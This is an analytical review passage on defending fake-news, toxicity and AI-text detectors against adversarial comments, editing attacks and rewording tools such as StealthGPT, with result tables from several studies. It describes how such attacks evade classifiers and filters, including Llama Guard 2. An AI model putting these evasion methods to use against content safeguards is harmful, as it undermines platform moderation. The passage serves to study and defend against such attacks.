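Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested commercial detectors on English passages, including 160 human-written ones of under 50 words. All the human texts were from before 2020. The table shows the share of these short human passages that each detector wrongly flagged as AI-written. The RoBERTa detector is an older, free one trained on GPT-2 text.

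| Type of passage | Pangram | GPTZero | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 1.9% | 3.0% | 29.5% |
| Restaurant reviews | 2.5% | 3.3% | 36.7% |
| Blogs | 0% | 1.7% | 48.7% |
| News | 0% | 0% | 36.1% |

A third commercial service, OriginalityAI, refused some passages as too short. The zeros for news mean little, because the published percentages suggest there were only nine such passages.

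Jabarian and Imas recommend that an organisation first decide what false-positive rate it can accept, then set the detector's threshold to meet it. Across passages of all lengths, Pangram met a limit of 0.5% and still caught nearly all the machine-written text. The sample of short passages is too small to confirm this for comments, because at a true rate of 0.5%, 160 human passages would produce only about one error. The Korean comments are also much shorter than those passages, averaging 11 words.

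Rewording can hide machine-written text from some of these services. StealthGPT is a tool sold for this purpose. After it rewrote the passages, GPTZero missed around half or more of them in most categories, but Pangram still caught most of them.

A retrieval attack uses a comment that a person wrote, so a detector of machine-written text would flag that comment only as often as it flags other human comments.

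### Training the detector on attack comments

Adversarial training adds attack texts with their correct labels to a classifier's training data. A fake-news detector, for example, is trained on accurate articles with misleading comments, labelled real, and on fake articles with reassuring comments, labelled fake.

Tong and colleagues trained CogniDir on their three kinds of misleading comment (fact distortion, logical confusion and emotional manipulation). They adjusted the mix after every pass through the training data so that the detector got more of the comments it handled worst.

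For each kind of comment *j*, they measure the detector's accuracy *a*<sub>j</sub> on a separate set of articles. They also calculate *q*<sub>j</sub>, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the detector gave to the correct labels. These produce a vulnerability score,

*s*<sub>j</sub> = −*a*<sub>j</sub> log *q*<sub>j</sub> − (1 − *a*<sub>j</sub>) log(1 − *q*<sub>j</sub>),

and the next round's share of comments of kind *j* is

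(*s*<sub>j</sub> + 1) / ∑<sub>k</sub> (*s*<sub>k</sub> + 1).

At the start of training, accuracy was 82% with fact distortion, 69% with logical confusion and 59% with emotional manipulation. If *q* were 0.75, 0.60 and 0.50 respectively, the scores would be 0.49, 0.64 and 0.69, and the shares 31%, 34% and 35%.

These shares are nearly equal because the formula adds 1 to every score. Each article gets only six comments, so the shares come to 1.85, 2.04 and 2.11 comments. Tong and colleagues round down and give any leftover comment to the kind with the largest remainder, so each kind gets two, the same as without weighting. A kind would need roughly 40% of the weight to get a third comment.

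The detector's accuracy nevertheless improved a lot during training, rising to 90% with fact distortion, 83% with logical confusion and 82% with emotional manipulation. The table gives F1 on attacked articles before and after adversarial training.

| Detector | Weibo16 | Weibo20 | RumourEval-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dEFEND | 0.727 → 0.745 | 0.557 → 0.585 | 0.407 → 0.687 |
| Dual-CAN | 0.366 → 0.578 | 0.436 → 0.580 | 0.377 → 0.546 |
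| GenFEND | 0.578 → 0.867 | 0.640 → 0.761 | 0.456 → 0.606 |
| CogniDir | 0.792 → 0.945 | 0.728 → 0.947 | 0.552 → 0.812 |

Every detector benefited, and CogniDir did best on all three datasets. It's less clear that the weighting is the reason. When Tong and colleagues replaced the vulnerability scores with random ones, average F1 fell by 16 points, a surprisingly large drop for a change that should move few comments. They did not test fixed, equal shares, the obvious comparison.

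They also don't report how the trained detector performs on articles with only ordinary comments. A detector could resist misleading comments by learning to ignore all comments, including useful ones, and F1 on attacked articles alone wouldn't reveal this.

#### Attacks from models not used in training

The same three language models wrote both the training and test comments. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not exhaustively test attacks using other models or prompts, and that their comments can't fully represent naturally occurring ones.

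In one of the researchers' own experiments, Qwen-32B wrote all the attack comments, and F1 on RumourEval-19 was much higher under attack (0.924) than on the original comments without an attack (0.822). The researchers suspect that the detector had partly learned to recognise Qwen's style. If misleading comments always sound like Qwen, a detector can discount any comment that does. Using three models to write the comments lowered F1 to 0.812, but the detector could still have learned all three styles. Training it on comments from two of the models and testing it on comments from the third would be a simple way to check.

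Retrieved comments don't have a generator's style to recognise, so this training may do little against them. A platform could train on real comments moved from articles with the opposite label, but Tong and colleagues tested only generated ones.

### Switching off parts of a toxicity classifier

Furniturewala and Zubiaga tried to make toxicity classifiers resist editing attacks without retraining them. BERT and RoBERTa each have 144 attention heads, components that determine how much each word draws on the others. For each head, the researchers set its output to zero, ran the classifier on edited texts that had fooled it, and checked whether it did better.

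Switching off the most vulnerable head corrected 70.4% of the successful edits against RoBERTa on Jigsaw and 50.5% of those against BERT. On ToxiGen, it corrected about 24% for each model. Llama Guard 2's accuracy on edited ToxiGen texts rose from 3.3% to 40.6%, but the researchers did not measure the effect on unedited texts. For BERT and RoBERTa, heads chosen using half of the edited texts worked equally well on the other half.

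They then compared this method, using two heads, with two kinds of retraining. The first, gradient training, nudges the word representations much as their attack does, but while the classifier is being trained. The second adds edited texts to the training data. Each cell of the table gives accuracy on ordinary texts, then on edited texts.

| Classifier | No defence | Two heads off | Gradient training | Training on edited texts |
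|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.9% / 0.0% | 94.7% / 66.0% | 95.0% / 42.7% | 88.7% / 65.8% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.5% / 0.0% | 93.9% / 73.1% | 94.9% / 69.0% | 83.6% / 59.1% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3% / 0.2% | 81.4% / 29.1% | 83.2% / 35.0% | 82.9% / 45.3% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2% / 0.0% | 85.5% / 29.8% | 86.9% / 38.7% | 86.5% / 58.9% |

Switching off heads seems to work best on Jigsaw, and training on edited texts works best on ToxiGen. The gradient results on Jigsaw come from the best point in training. After one more pass through the data, accuracy on edited texts fell to 10.9% for BERT and 12.4% for RoBERTa.

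#### Which comments does switching off heads rescue?

The Jigsaw gains come almost entirely from harmless comments that the attack had made look toxic. Furniturewala and Zubiaga repeated the test with different mixes of toxic and harmless texts. For RoBERTa on Jigsaw, the gain fell almost in a straight line from 87 percentage points when 10% of the edited texts were toxic to 10 points when 90% were. Extending the line to 100% gives a gain of about zero. The next table shows the same calculation for all four classifiers, in percentage points.

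| Classifier | Gain on edited toxic texts | Gain on edited harmless texts | Change on ordinary toxic texts | Change on ordinary harmless texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 0 | 74 | −21 | +1 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 0 | 97 | −41 | +3 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 13 | 34 | −2 | +1 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 40 | 26 | +1 | −3 |

On Jigsaw, the method is useless against filter evasion because it catches essentially none of the edited toxic comments. It also makes RoBERTa miss 41 more of every 100 unedited toxic comments. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this loss because only 8% of the ordinary test comments are toxic and the classifier gets slightly better on the rest. These heads probably help detect toxicity, so without them the classifier labels more comments harmless. On ToxiGen, the method catches some edited toxic texts, particularly with RoBERTa.

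All these results are for edits made against the original classifier. An attacker with white-box access could make new edits against the altered classifier, and Furniturewala and Zubiaga don't report how well it would resist them.

The benefits also varied by the group mentioned in the text. With two heads off, BERT corrected 49.7% of the edited Jigsaw comments mentioning Black people and 57.5% of those mentioning white people, compared with 67.1% overall. Some smaller groups had rates of 90% or more, but from fewer than 30 comments each. On ToxiGen, BERT corrected 40.6% of the edited texts about Native Americans, while texts about Chinese people and people with disabilities had some of the lowest rates. Most of the Jigsaw attacks made harmless comments look toxic, so a low rate on Jigsaw mainly means that harmless comments mentioning that group are still more likely to be removed.

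### Accounts and private training data

Le and colleagues also suggest that platforms look for fake accounts or allow only users with verified identities to comment. Either defence would make it harder to post the 12 comments needed to overcome a filter, whether those comments were copied, edited or generated. Verification would do little to stop a single comment from a real person's account, and it would exclude people who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

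Their other suggestion is for platforms to build their own fake-news training data and rely less on public fact-checking sites. This should weaken CopyCat most and would also make surrogates less accurate. But the platform would have fewer examples to learn from, and an attacker who prompts a language model for a misleading comment doesn't need the training data.
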